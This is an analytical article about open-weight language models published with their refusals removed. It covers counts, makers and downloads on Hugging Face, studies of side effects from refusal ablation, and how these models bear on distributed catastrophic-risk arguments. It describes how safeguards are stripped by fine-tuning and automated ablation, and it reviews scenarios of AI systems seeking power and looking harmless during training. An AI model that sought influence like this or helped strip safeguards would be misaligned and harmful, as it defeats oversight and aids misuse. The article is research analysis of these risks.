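# Open-Weight AI Models with Their Safeguards Removed, as Evidence About Distributed AI Risk

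## What modified open-weight models are and what question they bear on

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the trained numerical parameters that determine its output, so that anyone can download, run and change it. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released such models. People who download them often publish altered versions, and thousands of those versions no longer refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 3,471 such versions, plus 8,164 compressed copies, on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

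These altered models bear on a long-running argument about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Some accounts describe a single very capable system escaping human control, while others expect the harm to come from many systems controlled by many different people. Thousands of altered models with no common owner look like an early example of the second situation, but whether they are one depends on what the alterations change, who can undo them, and how much harm the models could do.

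### What a download includes

A language model converts text into numbers, runs those numbers through a long calculation, and predicts what text should come next. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation, usually billions of them. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them a little at a time until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text.

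After that first stage, a model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training, so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. Post-training adjusts the same weights as the first stage, so the tendency to refuse is part of the model rather than a separate program in front of it. Every download includes this tendency, and anyone who can change the weights can change it.

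Safeguards, meaning whatever limits harmful use, also include measures outside the weights. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can add filters, monitoring and account rules. Hadley (2026) writes in *Guardrails Under Test* that running the model privately removes the account, the logging, the content filter, and the provider who could cut off access.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After a download |
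|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present, but the new holder can change them |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) | Around the model | Present only if the new holder includes it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Around the model | Absent unless the new holder runs some |
| Logging and monitoring | On the host's servers | Absent; the developer cannot see private use |
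| Account bans | On the host's servers | Absent; there is no account to ban |
| Forced update or withdrawal | On the host's servers | Absent; the developer can publish a new version but cannot replace old copies |

The protection around an open-weight model depends on who is running it. Some developers write safety rules into the system prompt, but Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that people with full access to a model can leave that prompt out. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can restore outside safeguards by adding their own accounts and filters.

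### Kinds of derivative

The source model is the one the developer releases. A derivative is a modified version that someone else publishes. Derivatives come in several kinds, and the differences matter a good deal when counting them.

A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further on selected data, such as a company's documents or examples of answers to requests that the source model would refuse. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes the source model's behaviour when a user loads the two together. A refusal-ablated model is one whose weights someone has edited to suppress its tendency to refuse. This edit is called refusal ablation, or "abliteration" by the people who make these models. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often to get one model's lack of refusals and another's skill at reasoning. A repackaged copy is a derivative that someone,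 usually not its maker, has compressed or converted to another file format and republished.

People can apply these steps in sequence. For example, one person might merge two fine-tunes, a second might ablate the result, and a third might publish it in six compressed formats. Together they would add eight derivatives to a listing, six of them nearly the same model. A model family is everything that descends from one developer's line, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

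Many derivatives have nothing to do with refusals. Hadley acknowledges that organisations choose open-weight models for cost, privacy, legal compliance and control. Being able to adapt a model to a job is also part of the appeal. Derivatives whose makers set out to remove refusals, by any method, are usually called "uncensored".

### From fine-tuning to a paid service

Fine-tuning was the first method used to remove refusals. Arditi and colleagues cite three papers from 2023 that used it, and it was cheap even then. Hadley gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model whose refusal rate fell to roughly one percent after less than $200 of further training.

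In June 2024 Arditi and colleagues explained why trained refusals are so easy to remove. They studied 13 chat models, trained separately by four developers and ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found that all shared a weakness, because refusal in each depended on a single pattern of internal activity. When the researchers suppressed this pattern, the models answered harmful requests, and when they strengthened it, the models refused harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

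*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later complicated the finding. It compares 11 categories of refusal and reports a distinct pattern for each, made up of a shared core and parts specific to the category. The shared core helps explain why one general edit has such a broad effect. Because some components of refusal remained after ablation, two people who ablate the same source model may get somewhat different results.

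Until late 2025, editing out a model's refusals required someone who understood its internals. According to 10a Labs, new software automated the process in November 2025. Automated edits made up more than half of that month's new original modified models. NPR reported that members of the U.S. House attended a demonstration of refusal-ablated models in late April 2026.

Companies then began selling access to uncensored models. According to 10a Labs, one company had commissioned a model from a hobbyist producer and was charging for its use. In September 2026, a startup in Palo Alto released a refusal-ablated version of a large Chinese open-weight model whose weights had been public for about a month. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes the intended customers as developers tired of refusals that block legitimate work, especially in cybersecurity.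 A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the startup's models still will not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. A paid service like this is in one respect easier to control than a free download, because the company that runs it can add limits or shut it down.

### Capability, willingness and disposition

Claims about these models often conflate three properties that can change separately: capability, willingness to comply, and disposition. A taxi driver has all three. Her capability includes how well she knows the streets and how quickly she can cross the city without an accident. Her willingness to comply shows in which fares she accepts, and she may turn away a passenger who wants her to chase another car. Her disposition is how she tends to drive, including what she does when nobody has asked for anything in particular. She may take the long route to run up the meter or,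 in a strange case, ignore the passenger and head for a destination of her own.

Removing a model's safeguards makes it carry out requests it would have refused. This is a real change, because people with bad intentions can now get its help. But the model is no more capable than before, and its willingness to comply is no evidence that it will start choosing its own goals.

Willingness to comply is one of a model's many stable tendencies, which is probably why people confuse it with the model's disposition as a whole. Hadley treats the two as the same thing, which does little harm in his own work on how models respond to people seeking help with terrorism. His organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, and the two models without safety training complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Those figures measure only willingness, so they don't show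 whether either model had also become more reckless, more deceptive or more inclined to act without being asked.

There is some evidence that the separation also exists inside the models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues traced recognizing harm and refusing to separate mechanisms. A model can still register a request as harmful after it stops refusing. Hadley's results show an outward sign of this, since in 15 percent of responses the model opened with a warning or a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. A model without refusals may therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer act on the distinction.

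### Two accounts of how catastrophe could happen

A unified risk model is an argument in which catastrophe comes from one AI system, or from copies acting as one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, supplies most of the premises in an unusually explicit form. His argument has six steps, each conditional on those before it:

1. By 2070 people can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power would help those plans succeed.
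2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, with more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone.
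6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 percent in 2021, and at more than 10 percent a year later.

The six steps do not specify the number of systems, and Carlsmith says explicitly that the danger covers "one AI system, or many". The unified model therefore needs an extra premise that he does not assume, which is that one system, or one set of copies, gets so far ahead that neither people nor rival systems can check it. Carlsmith calls this a "unipolar scenario", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He also provides a starting point for the opposite view by arguing that small risks taken by many separate actors can add up to catastrophe with no single system as the cause.

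In a distributed risk model, catastrophe comes from many AI systems with different owners or aims. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, rejects the picture of a single malicious system that surprises its makers. He expects machine learning to get very good at meeting easily measured targets, such as reducing reported crimes, but to fall short on what people care about, such as actual safety. Training may also produce systems that seek influence, because such systems have good reason to perform well during training. They stay useful and look innocuous while society comes to depend on them. Then a shock such as a war or serious cyberattack sets off what he calls a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems go wrong together and people cannot recover.

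In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), competing companies hand their management to software because companies that hold back lose business. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, regulators lose track, and production eventually uses up resources that people need to live. The story doesn't require any system to secretly want influence. It ends the same way when Critch changes which jobs the software takes first and how banks respond. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one system or company would not be enough, because the competitive pressure would remain.

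| | Unified model | Christiano's distributed model | Critch's distributed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exists | One dominant system, or copies acting as one | Many capable systems throughout business and government | Many automated companies that trade with each other |
| Why it goes wrong | Flawed objectives make power useful to the system | Training favours measurable targets and may favour influence-seeking | Competition rewards production and squeezes people out |
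| Why people accept it | The system is useful and behaves well in tests | The systems are useful and look harmless | Companies that automate slowly fall behind |
| Why correction fails | The system has outgrown everyone able to stop it | Too many systems fail at once in a society that relies on them | Stopping one company leaves the pressure in place |

Uncensored derivatives partly match the two distributed columns, because they have many owners and no one directs them all. But Christiano and Critch both describe systems that already run companies, police forces or armies, while a model answering questions on somebody's laptop runs no such institution. The derivatives are therefore better evidence about how control over AI can become distributed than about what distributed systems would do with real power.

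### The three claims

Three claims have to hold before this population can count as strong evidence for a distributed risk model.

The first is that the derivatives differ in disposition. The developer of one popular removal program denies this. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". But Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that some refusal-ablated models had a "bubbly persona" and treated a plan to build a bomb as a great idea. Such encouragement goes beyond compliance, though a few anecdotes cannot establish whether the edit caused it or the source model was already that cheerful. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested for side effects more systematically and reports that the edit also shifts decisions unrelated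 to refusing.

The answer matters because a thousand derivatives that behave alike are, for many purposes, one model with a thousand owners. Researchers who study diversity express this as an effective number, which is the number of equally common or fully independent kinds that would give the same measured diversity as the actual population. Suppose that each of 100 derivatives has a 1 percent chance of some dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one derivative has one is about 63 percent. If all 100 behave identically, the chance stays at 1 percent, but then every copy has the fault at once. Christiano's scenario depends on this kind of general failure, so a finding that the derivatives are all alike would weaken the argument that at least one of them is likely to be dangerous, but not the argument based on his scenario.

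The second claim is that nobody can correct them all. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that a system is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from succeeding. A point of correction is a person or body able to change, withdraw or stop all running copies of a model. A model that runs only on its developer's servers has one, but an open-weight model appears to have none, since every download is a separate copy and, as 10a Labs found, repackaged copies stay available after the original is removed. Partial control may still be worth having, because deleting a model from a hosting site makes the next download harder, even though it doesn't remove the copies on private computers.

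The third claim is that such a population could cause a catastrophe, which could happen by two different routes. In the first, many people use the models to do harm, each for their own reasons. This requires capable models that comply, and it could happen even if every derivative did nothing but answer requests. In the second, the models cause the harm by acting on their own, as in Christiano's account. This requires a disposition to pursue something nobody asked for, the ability to plan, and enough access to the world to carry out the plan. A test in which a model without refusals complies with every harmful request provides evidence about the first route but hardly any about the second.

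## Counting the models, their makers and their copies

We need to know how many derivatives exist before we can tell whether they differ in disposition or whether someone could still withdraw them. Published totals range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, and most of the gap comes from different decisions about what to count.

Nearly every count uses Hugging Face, where each model has its own repository, a folder that holds the model's files and usually a page describing them. Researchers identify models without refusals mostly by their names, tags and descriptions, because running every model and asking it for something harmful would take too long. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models by June 2024 and that each takes at least ten minutes to install, which comes to at least 13 years on a single machine.

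### From search terms to originals and copies

10a Labs searched for 43 terms that strongly suggest a model lacks refusals and 12 more that suggest it only in context, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It also reviewed everything that 15 prolific makers had published. Together, these searches found 17,727 candidate repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026.

A search that wide picks up a lot of unrelated material, so 10a Labs used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the candidates, and it rejected 30.3 percent as false matches. The remaining 12,360 repositories consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 training datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious.

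The larger number overstates how many models there are, because it includes datasets and about two thirds of the entries are repackaged copies. The 3,471 originals come closer, but 10a Labs counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, so nearly identical edits of the same source model by two people count as two models.

Each original has about 2.4 copies on average, but other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, more than nine for each. Without that maker, the average falls to about 1.9.

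### Makers and redistributors

10a Labs found at least 1,055 makers of the originals and at least 1,011 redistributors of the copies. Only 24 percent of the makers also redistribute, so the total is roughly 1,800 accounts.

Sixty-one percent of makers published only one model, and together they made less than a fifth of the originals. The 22 most prolific accounts made 31 percent of the originals.

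Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of all copies. The largest made 2,905, or 36 percent. It is partly automated and takes requests from the public, in about 3,000 discussion threads so far. The second made 936 and chose models by searching their descriptions for words such as "uncensored". That account and its models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. The third made 364, a small part of its output of more than 26,000 models of all kinds.

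These figures may understate the concentration, because the person behind the account with 364 copies claims to belong to the team that runs the largest account. If the two accounts are one operation, it made 40 percent of the copies. An account is only a rough stand-in for a person or group, and that applies to the makers as well.

### Growth before and after automation

Output rose sharply when software that automates refusal ablation appeared in November 2025. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055 over the same period, and the newcomers were less likely to stop after one model. About 49 percent of those who used the new software published only one, compared with 69 to 75 percent of those who used fine-tuning.

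The software explains only part of the jump. Automated edits made up 54 percent of new originals in early 2026, which leaves around 155 a month that people apparently made some other way, well above the old rate. Some of those may also be automated, because the descriptions of a fifth of all originals don't indicate the method, and another 17 percent mention refusal ablation without identifying the software.

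The rise may also look steeper than it was. 10a Labs assigned each repository to the month it was published, but its search could find only repositories that were still online. Models published in 2024 and deleted before the search are missing from the 2024 figures.

Growth had been slowing shortly before the software came out. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tracked monthly releases up to August 2025 and found rapid acceleration in late 2024, then a slowdown. It suggests that growth slowed because developers were releasing fewer notable source models. If that is right, the supply of uncensored models depends on both how easy the edit is and how many new models there are to edit, and these can change independently.

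### Downloads

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* better measures how widely these models have spread, because it includes downloads. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for 18 terms, kept the models that generate text, and by 9 September 2025 had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. These were less than half of one percent of the more than 2 million models on the site by then.

The 8,608 uncensored repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, with figures missing for 837 of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model, had 38.4 million. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 mainstream open models, which had more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. That is around 2 million per model, compared with an average of about 5,500 per uncensored repository.

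Most accounts got far fewer downloads than the average. The top five accounts served 60.6 percent of downloads, the top ten 76.8 percent and the top 20 85.8 percent. The paper's abstract attributes the 60 percent to the top 5 percent of accounts instead of the top five, and 10a Labs repeats this. The abstract's version is almost certainly wrong, because 5 percent of 1,303 accounts is about 65, and the top 20 alone served nearly 86 percent of downloads.

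Sokhansanj takes the concentration as a sign that making reliable uncensored models requires expertise and resources. But these figures describe the accounts that host the models, which may not have made them. The leading account, with 21.5 percent of downloads, is the redistributor that also leads 10a Labs' list. 10a Labs found many one-time makers, so it seems more likely that many people can make these models but only a few have built a large audience for them.

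A large number of copies doesn't imply a large number of users. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed versions made up 47.5 percent of repositories but only 10.1 percent of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts compressed derivatives at about 4 percent of downloads across Hugging Face.

The general point probably holds, but the exact share of 10.1 percent is doubtful. It would amount to about 4.4 million downloads, yet the leading redistributor, which specialises in compressed copies, had 9.2 million by itself. Sokhansanj left a third of the repositories out of the compression analysis because their labels were unclear, which may explain the mismatch.

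### Why downloads are not users

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for certain files as downloads, including requests that retrieve only information about a file. Fetching a whole repository of GGUF files, a common format for compressed models, adds one download per file. People who rent computers by the hour may download the same model each time they start a new machine.

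Download counts can also understate how much a model is used. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Hugging Face's counter also leaves out downloads from the separate library run by Ollama, a popular free program for running models at home. This gap is serious because 43 percent of the applications that 10a Labs examined refer to Ollama, while only 14 percent refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face.

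yjernite, in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post for Hugging Face's research-data group, adds saved copies, changing network addresses and the removal of suspected spam to the list of problems. Users have even seen supposedly cumulative totals go down, as they describe in a forum thread called *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

The figures are still useful despite these problems. A gap as wide as the one between 5,500 and 2 million is unlikely to come from counting errors alone. But the figure of 43.1 million downloads is not even a rough estimate of how many people downloaded the models.

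### Why the totals disagree

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025, which is surprisingly high for a count that ended four months before the automated software appeared. Makers had published only about 2,000 originals by the end of October 2025, according to 10a Labs' figures. At 2.4 copies each, originals and copies together would total fewer than 7,000 repositories.

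Part of the difference comes from the starting dates. The earliest models in Lin and colleagues' list appeared on Hugging Face in March 2022, while 10a Labs left out everything before January 2024 and so missed the first big wave of 2023.

The definition matters more, because Lin and colleagues include any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any. Their most downloaded entry, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French developer Mistral AI released itself. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are developers' own releases, and those seven account for about 40 percent of all downloads in the count. These are source models, so their downloads are no evidence of how many people remove safeguards.

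Sokhansanj's total is too broad in a different way. The search terms include "roleplay", which also matches interactive fiction models whose makers may never have changed the models' refusal behavior, and Sokhansanj kept ambiguous cases in the count.

Journalists reported simpler totals in 2026. NPR reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 refusal-ablated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. In July, Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 models carrying any of three common tags. Both totals appear to be plain search results, since neither article mentions removing false matches or separating copies from originals. NPR's tenfold rise compares the number of models listed at two dates, while 10a Labs' growth figures track how many people published each month.

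| Count | Latest data | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including some developers' own releases; copies included | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text-generating models that match 18 search terms; copies included | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs, all entries | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets since January 2024 | 12,360 |
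| 10a Labs, originals | March 2026 | Models whose makers deliberately removed safeguards | 3,471 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Refusal-ablated models listed on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |

The best available count of the times someone deliberately removed a model's safeguards and published the result is 3,471, but it is nine months old. If makers have kept up the pace of early 2026, the number has nearly doubled since.

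### How often the sorting goes wrong

Only Lin and colleagues measured how often their method misclassifies models. They built a network linking each model to the models and datasets used to make it, then trained a classifier to categorise models based partly on their neighbours. A model fine-tuned from an uncensored one on a dataset of harmful text is probably uncensored, even if its description doesn't mention it.

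They tested their method on 2,436 models with known labels, half with safeguards and half without, so guessing would be right about half the time. The method was right 99 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a keyword search and 85 percent for a language model that read each model's description. One of its mistakes was labelling Meta's Llama-3.2-1B uncensored because the model's page includes a warning about unpredictable output.

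10a Labs used a method close to the two weaker ones. It searched for keywords and then had GPT-5 sort the results. The 85 percent came from a Llama model, and GPT-5 is probably better at the job. When Sokhansanj compared the two on a related task, judging whether a response complied with a harmful request, GPT-5 agreed with human labels 99.7 percent of the time and the same Llama model 68.3 percent. But 10a Labs didn't check even a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate for its 3,471 originals is unknown, and the true number could be higher or lower.

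As a final check, Lin and colleagues ran some of the models. They report that all 84 supposedly uncensored models in the test were uncensored, although these still refused about three in ten harmful requests on average. The check is weaker than it sounds because only 48 of the 84 were picked at random, 12 for each way of making such a model. The other 36 were the models from which people had made those 48. Compressed copies make up about three quarters of the whole list but only 12 of the random picks. Finding all 12 correctly labelled is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 22 percent among compressed copies.

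### Unpublished models and running systems

All these counts cover only published models. Someone can remove a model's refusals at home and never upload the result, and the software that caused the rise in published models also makes this easier. No one has a good estimate of how many private versions exist.

Other hosting sites are a smaller problem. 10a Labs didn't search ModelScope or Gitee, two Chinese sites, or sites that offer direct downloads. Sokhansanj argues that far fewer people use the alternatives to Hugging Face, and Lin and colleagues found that 33 percent of their models were also on five other platforms. Many of the models on those sites are therefore probably duplicates, which make the models easier to get but add little variety.

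None of these figures measures how many copies of the models are running, which is the most important omission for arguments about distributed risk. A repository is a set of files that does nothing until somebody loads the model and sends it a request, and it may have thousands of running copies or none. Any scenario in which the models themselves act depends on the running copies.

Internet scans for Ollama come closest to a count of those. The program normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some owners open it to the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) notes that Ollama's interface has no built-in authentication, so anyone who finds an open machine can use it.

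SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found a total of 175,108 such machines over 293 days, though not all were online at once. Thirty-six percent of the machines appeared only once, while about 23,000 kept reappearing and produced most of the activity. Some machines may have been counted more than once, because the address of a home internet connection can change.

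A SentinelLABS scan found at least 201 machines with system prompts that tell the model to drop its safety limits. This is not a count of uncensored derivatives, since anyone can give such a prompt to an unmodified model, and a refusal-ablated model doesn't need one. The scan also misses every computer whose owner left Ollama on its default setting.

Few of the running copies were on commercial hosting services, at least in 2025. In October of that year, Sokhansanj checked the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models on many companies' servers, and found only one that was uncensored. Most running copies are therefore probably on machines that people own or rent themselves. The models' sizes are consistent with this, since 41 percent of 10a Labs' entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card.

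## Testing whether removing refusals changes other behaviour

The developer Philipp Weidmann described a model without refusals as just "an answering machine" when Stokel-Walker asked him whether such models exist to help criminals. He had made much the same point to NPR in May, when he compared AI to a search engine and called models "tools". He wasn't reporting a test of side effects, but his phrase, taken literally, implies that a refusal-ablated model behaves exactly like its source model unless someone asks for something the source model would refuse.

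Others expect wider changes, including Hadley, who argues in *Guardrails Under Test* that models with their refusals removed can behave differently in other ways. This is plausible because each weight in a model contributes to many calculations, so an edit aimed at one behaviour can disturb others, though the disturbance could be too small to notice.

If Weidmann is right, refusal-ablated derivatives bring no new dispositions into circulation, only a greater willingness to comply.

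### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares each modified model with the model it was made from. If a researcher instead compares a group of uncensored models with a group of ordinary ones, any difference could come from the models' size, age or developer. The same person should have made every modified model, since people use different procedures. The researcher also has to run both models in each pair with the same software, numerical precision and prompt format, because any of these can change the output.

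The choice of task also matters, because if the source model refuses some of the questions, its results will differ from the derivative's simply because it answered fewer questions. A task that neither model refuses avoids this problem.

Researchers should preregister their main measures, which means writing them down before collecting data. Someone who checks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one.

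A further control would be to make a second edit of the same size in a random direction. If that changes the behaviour just as much, the effect probably comes from disturbing the weights in general rather than from removing refusals.

### Stock picks from two pairs of models

In July 2026, Fafuła ran a test that meets all of these conditions except the random edit. The test came from a simulated investment fund he runs on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Each model played a research director who reads four analysts' briefs and a debate about a company, then predicts whether its share price will rise or fall. The model also had to state its confidence and write one sentence criticising its own decision.

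Fafuła chose the task of predicting weekly prices because the models had almost no chance of doing it well. If skill can't help, a consistent difference between two models with identical information must come from a tendency in one or both of them.

He used one model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, each paired with a refusal-ablated version by the same maker. Each of the four models judged 60 stocks five times in each of 18 weeks, for 21,600 decisions in total. The two original models, which made half of those decisions, never refused.

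| Measure | Change in Gemma | Change in Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that the price will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered and confirmed |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 | Exploratory |
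| Words such as "although" per 100 words of self-criticism | +1.39 | +1.00 | Exploratory |
| Share of predictions with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points | Exploratory |

Both ablated models were more optimistic than their source models. Out of 60 stocks, the ablated Gemma model predicted about seven more rises a week than its source, and the ablated Qwen model about four more. The 95 percent confidence intervals for these increases are 8.5 to 16.0 percentage points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

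A rising market doesn't explain the gap either. Polish shares rose over the period, but both models in each pair were given the same news, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. It was positive in 16 of the 18 weeks for each model family. Fafuła began with 20 large companies and added 40 medium-sized ones only after finding an effect, which appeared in the second group too.

The ablated models had not simply become less competent either. All four produced correctly formatted answers every time, and repeated runs on the same stock agreed in 91 to 95 percent of cases. However, the ablated Gemma model was somewhat vaguer about what would change its answer, citing a specific price or level 85 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for its source model.

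The ablated Gemma model's optimism would have affected a real portfolio. On the large companies, its portfolio gained 0.57 percent a week when the market rose and lost 0.61 percent when it fell, while the source model's portfolio stayed close to zero in both cases. Someone who switched to the ablated model to avoid refusals would have taken on more market risk without choosing to.

Fafuła calls these changes collateral damage and rejects the idea that the ablated models were just speaking more freely. The source models refused nothing, he argues, so there was no hidden opinion to release. He adds that removing inhibition should make a model more confident, but the two families moved in opposite directions.

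The argument is less convincing than the measurements. Safety training could make a model cautious in general, and that caution can appear as pessimism or hedging without producing a refusal. An edit that removed some of this caution would make a model more optimistic and less inclined to express doubt, which happened in both families. The main evidence against this explanation is that Gemma became less confident. Its average confidence fell by less than one hundredth of the scale, but the share of answers with confidence of 0.60 or below rose from 16 to 30 percent. Under either explanation, the edit changed decisions unrelated to refusing.

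### Failed predictions and contaminated files

Fafuła preregistered three predictions, and only the one about optimism was fully confirmed. He also expected the ablated models to give fewer answers with confidence of 0.45 or below, but such answers made up at most 0.2 percent of the total for any of the four models, so the measure could not show a meaningful decrease. When he raised the cutoff to 0.60 after seeing the data, the ablated Gemma gave more low-confidence answers, contrary to his prediction.

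His third prediction was that the ablated models would express less doubt in words. He had promised to list the words that count as doubt before the run but wrote the list afterwards, so he treats the result as exploratory. The result also depends on the list, because the Gemma score goes up instead of down if words such as "although" are included.

Fafuła also caught two errors that could have produced false findings. In a pilot study, he had compared two models compressed with different software, and ablation appeared to remove expressions of doubt, including low-confidence answers. But when the models were uncompressed, the ablated Gemma model gave more low-confidence answers than the original.

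The other error was in the main study. The ablated Gemma model came with an outdated template (the file that arranges messages into the format a model expects), which garbled the instructions. Fafuła found the problem by checking whether both models received identical text. He threw out the affected run and collected all 5,400 decisions again.

Compression and faulty templates confound experiments, but they may also affect people who download models. Most uncensored repositories hold compressed copies, and any faulty template comes with the download. Some differences between derivatives in everyday use may therefore come from how people package them rather than from the removal of refusals.

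Even the optimism result rests on limited evidence. The study covers one task, in Polish, with one assigned role, and one person modified both models using a procedure that isn't fully public. Fafuła acknowledges that the shift might reflect general positivity rather than a change specific to investment. That would fit Samuel Hunter's description of refusal-ablated models as "bubbly", but confirming it would require tests outside finance.

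### Side effects on other tasks

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found a change more closely related to refusal. It compared a Llama model with its refusal-ablated version on translations and summaries of criminal cases. Judges flagged 12.3 percent of the original model's summaries for sanitising the material, compared with 3.7 percent of the ablated model's. The researchers read some of the summaries and found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence.

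The source model hadn't refused to summarise these cases, so a test that counts refusals would have missed the difference. But sanitising a crime and refusing to discuss it plausibly come from the same reluctance, so Weidmann could reasonably say that the ablated model was just a better answering machine. A technician at the court also noticed that it wrote at greater length, an informal observation that matches Fafuła's result.

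Two studies of how models report on themselves are harder to explain this way, and both include a random-edit control, which Fafuła's study lacks. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. They scored each model by its correct detections minus its false alarms. Refusal ablation raised the score in all five models tested, by between 14.6 and 58.2 points under the most favourable conditions. Random edits of the same size mostly had no such effect. But at one standard strength of insertion, the average gain from refusal ablation in one model was negligible.

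*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) covers a different kind of self-report, in which researchers ask a model whether it intended an answer. Models normally say yes more often when they wrote the whole answer than when it began with a prefill, which is text placed there by someone else. Refusal ablation narrowed this gap. In the largest Gemma model, the gap was 2.4 points after refusal ablation and 17.6 points, close to the original, after random edits. But in one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random edit narrowed the gap about as much as refusal ablation did.

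Ablation therefore made models better at noticing an inserted concept but worse at distinguishing their own answers from someone else's. "Less inhibited" doesn't describe both changes well. The Qwen result also shows why Fafuła's missing control matters, because any edit of similar size might have produced some of his effects. If so, the explanation would change, but the derivatives would still differ from their source models just as much.

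Other results favour the narrow view. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tests three models with probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes identified moral distinctions perfectly both before and after ablation. This rules out a large loss of that information, though the test may have been too easy to reveal a small one. The test also concerns what the models represent internally, and Fafuła's models could have kept all their information but weighed it differently.

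The same study found that the edit was more effective in some models than in others. On one set of harmful requests, it reduced refusals from 57.5 percent to zero in an OLMo model and from 100 percent to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90 to 47.5 percent in a Llama model. Two derivatives with the same label can therefore differ a lot even in the behaviour their makers meant to change.

*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) also reports no important difference. Training meant to give models particular personality traits worked about as well on uncensored versions as on the originals. This is weak evidence for the answering-machine view, because how easily a model adopts a personality is separate from the personality it has by default.

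Together these results make the strict version of Weidmann's claim hard to defend. But the measured side effects are mostly moderate, and none amounts to a model pursuing a goal of its own. Whether different models change in the same way is a separate question, which affects how many independent kinds of model there are.

### How often modified models comply

There is much more evidence about compliance, which the makers of modified models intend to increase. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with an average of 80.0 percent of the prompts, compared with 19.2 percent for the unmodified models.

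GPT-5 sorted each response into one of six categories. Sokhansanj counted full and partial answers as compliance, and errors and nonsense as refusals. About 3 percent of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, compared with none of the unmodified models' responses, so the edits did slightly more damage than the compliance rate shows.

The paper's preprint gave lower averages, 74.1 and 18.8 percent, and 10a Labs repeats the 74.1 figure. The published figures are better because the preprint used a less accurate AI judge than GPT-5. The preprint's judge agreed with human labels on compliance 89.0 percent of the time.

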